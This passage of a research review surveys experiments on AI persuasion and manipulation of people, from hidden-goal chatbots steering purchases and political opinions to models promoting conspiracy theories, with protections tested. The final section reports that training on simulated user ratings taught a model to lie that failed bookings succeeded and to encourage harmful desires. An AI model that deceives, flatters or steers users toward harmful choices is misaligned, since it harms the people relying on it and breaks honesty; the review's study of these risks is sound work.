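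Some people are much harder to steer than others, and 36% of players resisted the adversary in *Attractor Inversion*. George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small networks to behaviour in the first two games and looked at where each player's preference settled when choices went unrewarded. This baseline predicted how susceptible a player would be to the adversary (a correlation of −0.60). If they scored susceptibility as a change from the baseline, however, some of that correlation would appear by chance, because people who happen to start with an extreme score tend to score closer to the average later. George and colleagues propose that auditors use the measure to check whether a reward scheme is steering people's choices, but a company could also use it to pick its targets.

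### Predicting biased choices

An adversary trained on simulated people can only find the weaknesses that the simulation contains. The simulations of 2020 each modeled how people behave in a single game. Language models can stand in for people more broadly, because they can predict what people will do from a description of almost any choice.

The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on the results of psychology experiments. According to Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, the data included more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and Centaur predicted behaviour better than the specialised models psychologists had built for each task.

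Pirolli argues that Centaur leads away from a theory of the mind and towards a model of behaviour that leaves out cognition. This is a serious objection for psychology, but it hardly matters for exploitation, because a salesman who knows that customers will take the middle option can use that knowledge without understanding why they choose it.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises the more important concern here, that Centaur's success may partly reflect features of the datasets it learned from. A model that had learned the quirks of 160 laboratory tasks could fail in a situation unlike any of them, and an adversary would tend to create such situations. Dezfouli and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when their adversary did better against simulated players than against real ones (76% compared with 70%). They warn that a simulation can go wrong when an adversary pushes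 it beyond the behaviour it was fitted to.

Language models predict human choices with respectable but limited accuracy, even on problems like those they were trained on. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, trained a small language model on about 13,000 choices between gambles, such as $27 for certain against a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. They tried Centaur's training method and two others. On 1,462 new problems, all three predicted the share of people choosing each option with a typical error of about 12 percentage points. An older network designed for gambles, which takes numbers as input instead of a description in words, had an error of about 11 points. These group-level predictions would help someone who had to choose one offer for everybody, but they don't identify which customers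 will fall for it.

Pilli and Nallur (2026) studied bias more directly in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*. A chatbot gave 1,648 people six classic decision problems. Three tested framing, for example by giving the distance to a restaurant in miles or in minutes. The other three tested status quo bias, which is closely related to the default effect, by describing one investment, budget or job as the current one. Both biases appeared in conversation, as they do when such problems are given on paper.

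The likely cause here is the bias rather than the chatbot's arguments, because the researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the same problem. One of the framing problems separates the two less well, because it added a message about sustainability to a choice between public transport and a car, which gives people an argument as well as a frame.

Before each problem, the chatbot held either an easy conversation or a taxing one. In the easy version, it asked yes-or-no questions about topics such as musical taste. In the taxing version, it described a series of artists in terms of one another (the third performs as many shows as the second and earns half as much as the first) and told people to remember the details. People who had the taxing conversation reported more mental effort and, in some of the problems, showed a stronger bias. This suggests a channel that a static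 web page lacks, since a chatbot could tire someone out before offering the option it is designed to promote, though the study did not use the effect to steer anyone.

The researchers then asked language models to predict each person's decision from the conversation and some demographic details. The results were mixed, but seeing the conversation improved the predictions in several problems, and the models reproduced both the biases and the effect of mental load. Models from the GPT-4 family did better than the newer GPT-5. None of these prediction studies let a model choose which frame to use on somebody, which goes further than predicting that a frame will work.

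### A chatbot with a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, told a chatbot to steer people, without a separate prediction step. The 233 participants discussed either purchases or emotional difficulties with an agent based on GPT-4o. A participant in the purchases group might choose a fitness tracker for a person with a stated budget and list of needs. One of the four options met the needs within the budget. The others were a suspiciously cheap product available only to pre-order, a luxury model over the budget, and a tracker that cost little at first but needed a subscription. In the emotional scenarios, such as a quarrel with a close friend, the good option was to deal actively with the problem, and the bad ones were withdrawal, venting and self-blame.

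Participants rated the options, talked to an agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent had a secret goal, and its instructions awarded 100 points for steering the person to one particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options, and none for the good one. A third agent had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

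| Switched to a harmful option | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional difficulties | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases (35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the hidden goal), which would reduce the effect of the hidden goal from 33 percentage points to about 27. Either effect is far larger than the average of 1.4 percentage points in the government trials of nudging.

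The list of tactics had no detectable additional effect, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a gain or loss of ten points. In the ratings, tactics seemed to help the agent with purchases and hinder it with emotional difficulties, but the pattern is too uncertain to rely on. Tactics may also have made the agent's motive easier to notice. In general feedback about purchases, 29% of those whose agent had tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those whose agent had only the goal and nobody in the neutral group.

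The agent without the list also had some psychological guidance, which makes the comparison less stark. Its instructions were to reason about the person's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses linked to their personality, and it had their scores on a short personality test. GPT-4o had presumably also learned many sales techniques from its training text. The result does show that someone who knows nothing about manipulation can create a manipulative chatbot just by writing down the goal.

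The experiment does not show that a cognitive bias caused the effect. The subscription option seems to exploit present bias, since it charges little now and more later, but the experiment did not compare it with an otherwise identical product that charged everything at once. The agents could also lie. The one with the list of tactics fabricated information in about 4% of its replies about purchases, and many of its other replies relied on charm, flattery or changing the subject. Someone who buys a product because they believe a false claim about it may have reasoned well from what they were told.

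The study is stronger on the question of harm because every scenario had an option that the researchers had designed to be best. But they chose what counted as best, based on the needs of an imaginary customer. No money changed hands, the products had no brand names, and the agent was the only adviser available. These conditions make people easier to influence than they would be if they were spending their own savings and could search online. The researchers also excluded people with reported physical or mental health conditions, which works in the other direction because some of them might have been more vulnerable.

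### Google DeepMind's nine studies

The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are far larger, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and they attached some real consequences to the choices. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. They then either had at least five exchanges with a chatbot, Gemini 3 Pro, or read a set of cards, and answered again.

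The chatbot was always secretly assigned a side to argue for. In one condition, it was instructed to use manipulative tactics. In the other, it was given only the goal and instructed not to make things up or deceive anyone. This comparison is tougher than most because the cards argued for the same side, so the chatbot had to do better than a page of one-sided arguments.

Afterwards participants could act on their views. Those in the policy studies could sign a petition or give up part of a bonus to a campaign group. Those in the finance studies could stake an extra bonus on the investment plan they had just made, and those in the health studies could spend part of theirs on a trial of the supplement. (The campaign groups and supplements did not exist, as participants learned at the end.) The participant counts that Akbulut and colleagues report give these shares:

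| Outcome | One-sided cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The switching figures cover only people who initially favored the side opposite the one promoted to them. The effect stands out in finance, where conversation raised the share who switched by 27 to 30 percentage points compared with the cards, and the share who staked the bonus by 8 to 10 points. In the policy studies, the chatbot clearly changed opinions and won more petition signatures (39% to 40%, compared with 34%), but the increase in donations could be due to chance.

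On health, the chatbot given only a hidden goal did no better than the cards, and was worse at strengthening preferences that people already held. Participants found the model repetitive and rated its knowledge of health at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for policy. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training made it stick rigidly to the information in its instructions. The health cards were also unusually effective, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users.

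These differences make it risky to generalise from one subject to another, or from one country to another. Of the 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference. In the health and policy studies, for instance, Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves or their money, even though their existing views strengthened less.

The comparison between chatbot and cards is weak evidence about bias, because a chatbot can also answer questions and explain how a fund works. The researchers suggest that talking with it may have helped people in the finance studies get further into the technical detail. That would be a form of rational persuasion, even if the adviser was secretly arguing for one side. It is also not clear that anyone who staked the bonus chose badly. According to the instructions, the stake would double if the plan did well,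 halve if it did badly, and otherwise stay the same.

Comparing the two chatbots is a better test of manipulation, since both had a goal but only one was told to manipulate. Three subjects and four outcomes gave 12 comparisons, and the manipulative chatbot did significantly better in three. It strengthened existing preferences more often in finance and health, and it changed more people's minds about supplements. The instruction to manipulate made no detectable difference in the other nine, including every comparison whose outcome involved money. This agrees with Sabour and colleagues, who found that a list of tactics didn't help either. The groups here were far larger, with more than 1,000 people in each.

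### How often the model manipulated without instructions

Akbulut and colleagues also used a second language model to search every reply in the policy studies for eight manipulative tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, turning people against an out-group, social pressure, false promises, false urgency, sowing doubt about a person's surroundings, and sowing doubt about their perceptions. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies written under instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies written without them.

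The 8.8% comes from a chatbot that had a covert goal and instructions to win people over to it, with manipulation as one way of doing so. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary chatbot manipulates its users. A side experiment, in which the model talked to simulated participants, is a better guide to ordinary use. The model used one of the tactics in 1.9% of replies when told simply to help the person decide, 22.3% when given a hidden goal, and 64.5% when told to manipulate. Simulated participants brought out more manipulation than real ones, so the levels don't transfer, but the jump from 1.9% to 22.3% shows how much of the behaviour came from having a hidden goal.

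All these rates depend on the second model's judgement. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples. On a set of difficult cases, it agreed with human labels only 57% of the time, and experts and lay people didn't agree much with it or with each other. The line between mentioning a danger and exaggerating it is a matter of opinion.

In the policy studies, the model told to manipulate people used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as the other, but it changed only slightly more minds, and that difference could be due to chance. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely than others to end in a change of belief, while those in which it disparaged an out-group or raised doubts about the person's surroundings were more likely to. No tactic was significantly linked to what people did afterwards. These are correlations, and the causation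 could run the other way, since a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

Most of the eight tactics work on emotions or social pressure. None uses an anchor, a default or a reframed price, so the studies provide little evidence about whether a chatbot could exploit the errors these cause. The studies also took place on a platform the researchers controlled, and in the policy studies participants could not leave the browser window to check what they had read. Google DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), describes the work as a simulation of misuse and cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

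### Shopping

Companies have a reason to steer shoppers, but language models can also influence them without being asked to. Researchers at the University of California San Diego studied how language models summarise text for users (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*). The models changed the tone of the original in roughly a quarter of cases. Of the people who read a model's summary of a product review, 84% said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the review itself.

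This is close to a framing effect, but a summary also leaves out information. If the summary omitted the sentence about the battery failing, the buyer lacked a fact and may have made no reasoning error. The question was also hypothetical, and it is much easier to say you would buy headphones than to pay for them.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked about 2,000 people to choose an e-book to keep from a large catalogue, using either a conventional search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The search page gave sponsored books better positions, but only about 22% of its users chose one, barely more than the fifth expected by chance. When the chatbot was instructed to promote sponsored books, about 61% of its users chose one. Most people did not notice the steering,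 and labelling the books as sponsored did not significantly reduce it.

The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they can't have been better on average than the others, and the chatbot's promotion must have caused the difference. It is less clear how, because the chatbot decided which books to mention, how to describe them and how warmly to recommend them. This combined the arrangement of options with persuasion, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate a reasoning error from ordinary trust in an adviser. The harm is also uncertain, since someone looking for a detective novel may be happy with the sponsored one. The same technique would cost people more if the sponsored product were a high-interest loan, where the buyer can calculate afterwards how much money a worse choice lost them.

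## Experiments in which AI persuades through conversation

Political conversations make it easier to study what an AI system says apart from how it arranges options, because a chatbot arguing about housing policy has little to work with except its words, while one selling e-books can also decide which titles a shopper sees. The largest trials in the field also use political conversations. In nearly all of them, researchers instructed a language model to persuade people and measured how far their opinions moved. The trials leave little doubt that these conversations change opinions. Finding out whether evidence or reasoning errors cause the change requires finer comparisons, such as making a model argue without facts or letting it invent them.

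### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The largest trial is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. Almost 77,000 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

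The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions at random. Models given the simplest, "Be as persuasive as you can", moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Some techniques that psychologists and campaigners regard highly did worse than the simplest instruction, including moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by asking about the listener's experiences.

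In the British trial, a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but the British trial was much larger and could detect smaller differences. The trial doesn't show that the back-and-forth caused the extra persuasion, since seven exchanges with a chatbot usually contain far more than 200 words.

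The researchers also trained models to persuade. Teaching open models to imitate the most persuasive conversations made no detectable difference. The researchers had more success with a separate model that learned from more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the separate model picked the one it predicted would persuade most. This added 2.3 points to a starting effect of 7.3. A small model that can run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

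This is a modest version of the system imagined earlier, which tries many wordings and keeps the ones that work. It measurably added about one factual claim per conversation to the open models' arguments, though it could have led them to flatter people, make them feel guilty or exploit some unknown weakness in human judgement.

Information about the listener hardly made the model more persuasive. The researchers tried giving the model each person's initial opinion and reasons, and training it on data that also included age, gender, ideology and party. On average this added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than one point. This suggests that chatbots don't persuade people mainly by finding their individual weaknesses, since a profile should then have helped more. The evidence is limited because the profiles covered demographics and opinions but not loneliness, debts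 or impulsiveness, and even a chatbot without a profile could respond to whatever the person wrote.

The number of checkable claims was a better predictor, explaining 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all the conditions. Each additional claim went with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues also had a language model rate the claims for accuracy, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the share fell when the researchers pushed for persuasion. For a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, it was 62% under the instruction to use facts and 78% under the others. Nobody had asked for falsehoods in these conversations. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model needing that many facts will eventually "run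 out of good ones".

The researchers estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training, instruction and profile. Opinions would move by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. The chatbot would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% for the average condition. Inaccurate claims would therefore rise from about one per conversation to nearly seven, but accurate claims would also rise, from about five to about 16.

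Inaccuracy and persuasion therefore rose together, but the inaccuracy may not have caused the persuasion. In one condition, the researchers told a model to fabricate information, and it persuaded people no better than the same model did with the ordinary fact instruction. This was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, though, inaccurate claims had no extra effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. False claims don't seem to persuade better than true ones, but whether they persuade any worse matters more for the question of human error.

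### Voters in three countries

People usually hold firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about policy details. Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change opinions about candidates too, in experiments published in *Nature* in 2025 and run before the 2024 election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates. Participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

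*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that, among about 2,300 Americans, a conversation raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. About a third of the effect remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on people's votes at less than one percentage point. In Canada and Poland, opponents of the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points. The effect also reached double figures in an experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject on which many people have no settled view.

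The political scientist Lisa Argyle told Science News that the chatbot changed how warmly people felt about the opposing candidate but didn't change their view of their own candidate, and seldom changed how they planned to vote.

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the model became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from using facts. The researchers also classified 27 strategies that appeared in the conversations. Providing facts was among the best predictors of success, while emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were rarer and less effective. Similarly, Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change.

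So the factual content mattered, but people may still have judged it poorly. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. If voters could spot the falsehoods, the less accurate chatbot should have been less persuasive. The American figures don't show whether it was, because published accounts conflict. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters by 1.5. Science News reports 2.3 points for the pro-Harris chatbot and almost 4 for the pro-Trump chatbot.

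### Against champion debaters and professional canvassers

A human advocate with the same facts might have done just as well. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared language models with people and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness (0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance). However, the individual results varied a lot. Of the 12 comparisons, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already dated, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation.

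Newer models do better in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The human persuaders also included professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

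| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The AI's lead of 4.6 points over the debaters is based on its average across three experiments. In the debaters' own experiment, the lead was 6.0 points. The coaching had 43 debaters spend eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more claims, but their improvement of one point could be due to chance. No individual's estimated effect matched the AI's average.

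When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take 1.7. Without those limits, the AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. A typical conversation therefore contained about 1,900 words from the AI, compared with fewer than 300 from a coached debater.

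The limits also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could detect no remaining difference between people and AI. Each additional claim added less than the one before, with each doubling worth roughly 2.6 points and the increase from 12 claims to 37 worth about 4.

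The 89% describes differences between group averages, and individuals vary far more. The restricted AI was also slower and briefer, so the researchers did not test the effect of the number of claims separately. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, including among the human persuaders.

Typing put the humans at a disadvantage. They could not paste in prepared text or write while waiting for a reply. Someone speaking at an ordinary 150 words a minute would say about 240 words in the time a debater took to type 54. An AI that had to speak at a pace people can follow would lose much of its speed advantage.

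### Petitions and donations

People can change their answer on a questionnaire without acting on their new view. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and submitted their name and email address. A persuasive conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

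In the second experiment, the instruction to provide information about the issue was among the most effective of eight at changing opinions but the least effective at getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised signatures by 21.2 points, and building up from small commitments to larger ones raised them by 20.6. Letting the model combine all the techniques had the largest effect, at 23.7 points.

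The researchers detected no correlation between how much a version of the chatbot changed opinions and how many signatures it won. With only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, they could have missed a moderate correlation. But the result was the same in both experiments, which is a reason not to assume that a chatbot that changes questionnaire answers will change behaviour to match.

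Some of these techniques come closer to exploiting a quirk of judgement than a list of facts does. Building up from small commitments takes advantage of people's wish to be consistent, and another of the eight instructions had the model use the regret people might feel if they did nothing. But these two had effects similar to the others. All eight instructions increased signatures by 16 to 24 points, so the conversation itself seems to have mattered more than the technique.

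The harm is also hard to identify. The effect on signatures was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the effect on opinions among people who did not. Someone who agrees with a petition but hasn't got round to signing it may be glad of the push. Prompting supporters to act is a different process from winning over opponents, and a study that measures only opinions will not detect it.

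In the last part of the experts' trial, eighteen canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade participants to donate some or all of a £1 bonus. The AI's instructions were to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1, and the earlier conversations with the AI or the canvassers had no detectable effect on how much they donated. Donating £1 provided by researchers is also easier than making a monthly payment from one's own account.

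### Weighing the evidence or counting it

These results can be read as evidence that people respond sensibly to information. On this reading, most people know little about most policies, and they adjust their views when a chatbot tells them relevant facts. Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, calls that persuasiveness a good thing. The effect of removing facts and the weakness of emotional appeals both fit this reading. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026), susceptible people also tended to enjoy thinking more and to trust AI more.

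The other reading is that people take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case and cannot tell which claims are false. Judging a case by the number of claims is reasonable with a human speaker, because facts take effort to find, and someone who can list thirty in favour of a policy has probably studied it and may have a good case. A language model can list thirty for either side in seconds. If it would have listed just as many for the opposite conclusion, the length of the list is not evidence, although the individual facts may be.

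The experts' trial supports part of this second reading. After each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how far they felt their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were. The number of accurate claims also predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, accounting for 75% of the variation between groups instead of 89%. If people had been discounting the falsehoods, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

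However, missing a false claim is not necessarily a reasoning error, since nobody can check 37 claims during a short chat. The researchers also acknowledge that their data fit several explanations. Each claim might add a little evidence, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that suits the listener, or people might treat the number of claims itself as a cue. A direct test would add weak or irrelevant claims to a fixed set of strong ones. If the additions made the message more persuasive, that would suggest people were counting the claims rather than weighing the evidence.

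The follow-up weakly favours the information reading. Psychologists generally expect opinions to fade faster when people form them without much thought, but the AI's effect lasted at least as well, in proportion, as the human persuaders' effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. Still, about 85% of the AI's effect had gone, so a single conversation had little lasting effect by either route.

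Policy questions rarely have a correct answer, so it is hard to say whether a change of opinion was a mistake. This is easier to judge with conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a fact-checking model rated 91% of these theories false. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory. The figures are changes in belief on a 100-point scale.

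| Chatbot | Told to promote the theory | Told to debunk it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without instructions to be accurate, these models were about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. Making more false claims did not reliably make them more or less persuasive. When promoting theories, Claude made false claims 41% of the time and Grok 82%, yet their effects were similar. In the first two experiments, people also rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative than the debunking chatbot's. The paper reports the opposite from a pooled analysis of all four experiments, so the finding about ratings is less certain than the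 finding about changes in belief.

The chatbot could also mislead people with true statements. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the promoting chatbot still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. It could mention a suspicious coincidence and leave out the ordinary explanation, much as the savings-fund chatbot left out the fee. El-Sayed and colleagues would call this manipulation, and it left people worse off by any standard that values accurate beliefs.

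Truth did have some advantages. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. The gap was larger when Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. Debunking lowered the share who would publish a post supporting the theory by 24 points, while promotion raised it by no more than 9, an increase that could be due to chance. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public, where being wrong could damage their reputation. That agrees with Mercier's view that people are more vigilant than their critics assume, although this vigilance did not protect their private beliefs.

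The clearest sign of an error comes from much simpler experiments. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies by Tomaino and a colleague in which people discussed questions of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Everyone talked with a language model that argued against their view, but the researchers told some people that it was another participant. Those who believed they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had said that an AI can't really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

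An argument's soundness doesn't depend on whether the speaker can be persuaded. Arguing back also tests a claim, so people who don't do it may accept things they would otherwise have questioned. Because the researchers changed only what people believed about their partner, the quality of the AI's arguments can't easily explain the difference.

The same habit might explain some of the AI's lead over the debaters. Nobody told those participants which partners were machines, but replies of 300 words in under a second must have made many of them suspicious. Slowing and shortening the replies made the AI seem more human, and people may then have argued back more. The number of claims is still the better-supported explanation, because it also predicted which human persuaders did well. The effect of knowing that the partner is an AI may depend on the subject. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large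 language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which debunking worked whether they thought they were talking with an AI or a person.

The evidence partly supports both readings. Factual content changes minds, so presentation alone doesn't explain the effect, but people give false claims about as much weight as true ones. It also matters whether people had reason to expect persuasion. A voter who knows that a chatbot is campaigning has been warned, unlike someone who asks an apparently neutral assistant. No trial has yet shown that the number of claims by itself persuades people.

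### Protections that researchers have tested

The most effective protection so far is instructing the model to use only accurate claims. When Costello and colleagues gave GPT-4o this instruction, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, while its power to debunk them barely changed. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model declined to argue for the theory. In these, it often presented the facts against the theory instead, which lowered belief by 14 points. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of its usual effect.

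GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without the accuracy instruction. When told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 16%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. So a developer can build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but the other three models in that experiment usually complied. Someone who wants to mislead people and writes their own instructions can also leave out the accuracy instruction.

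Corrections worked well. After the promoting conversations, the researchers told people that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19 points in the first experiment, to 6 points below where it had started. These people received a detailed correction within minutes, from a system that had a record of exactly what they had heard. Someone misled at home is unlikely to have any of these advantages.

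Labels disclosing that a message comes from an AI look much weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which such labels did not reduce the messages' effect. Participants in the 2025 trials in Britain and in the election studies knew they were talking with an AI but still changed their minds. Tomaino's results raise the possibility that a label could increase the effect, if people stop arguing once they know their partner is a machine. A label that disclosed the chatbot's goal might work differently, though the voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew the chatbot's goal.

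Short lessons about AI are more promising. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants spent about 15 minutes role-playing a language model being trained. Afterwards they knew more about AI and were less susceptible to persuasive AI in a range of realistic scenarios. It isn't clear why, because neither their AI literacy scores nor their trust in AI explained the change. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that such lessons help in politics too. Both results fit a pattern in the conspiracy experiments, where frequent AI users were harder to persuade in either direction and people who trusted AI were easier to persuade.

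People who become harder to persuade in either direction are less vulnerable to misleading arguments, but they are also harder for the same chatbots to talk out of false beliefs. A good lesson would weaken misleading arguments more than sound ones, as the accuracy instruction did for GPT-4o. To test for that, researchers would have to teach people about AI and then have some of them talk to a truthful chatbot.

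## Training experiments in which manipulation appears without being requested

Most of the chatbots in the experiments above had instructions to change someone's mind. To test whether manipulation can emerge without such instructions, researchers train a model towards an ordinary goal, such as good ratings or more sales, and compare its behaviour before and after training. Several teams have done this since 2024, mostly with small models and simulated people.

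Developers typically train a language model in three stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example replies to instructions. In preference training, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust it to produce replies that score well with a reward model, which predicts people's ratings.

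The ratings can come from paid raters or from users who click a thumbs-up button. A model normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, so a model trained on their ratings can also learn which tricks work on which kinds of users.

### Learning to please simulated users

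*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot learns directly from its users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta whose safety training made it behave well in most of the test conversations. Other language models played the users, and their ratings were the only reward. After each round of conversations, training made replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely. The researchers wrote the simulated users so that harmful behaviour could earn good ratings in four settings.

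| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage the desire and leave out the consequences |
| Booking a trip | Good news, although the booking software always failed | To claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A pleasant first experience of something harmful | To play down the risks, so that more users tried it |
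| Politics | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. This surprised the researchers, because their method relied only on random variation in the model's replies to find new strategies, and the best-rated replies often contradicted the model's safety training. They saw the same pattern in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, including a version more than three times the size of the Llama model.

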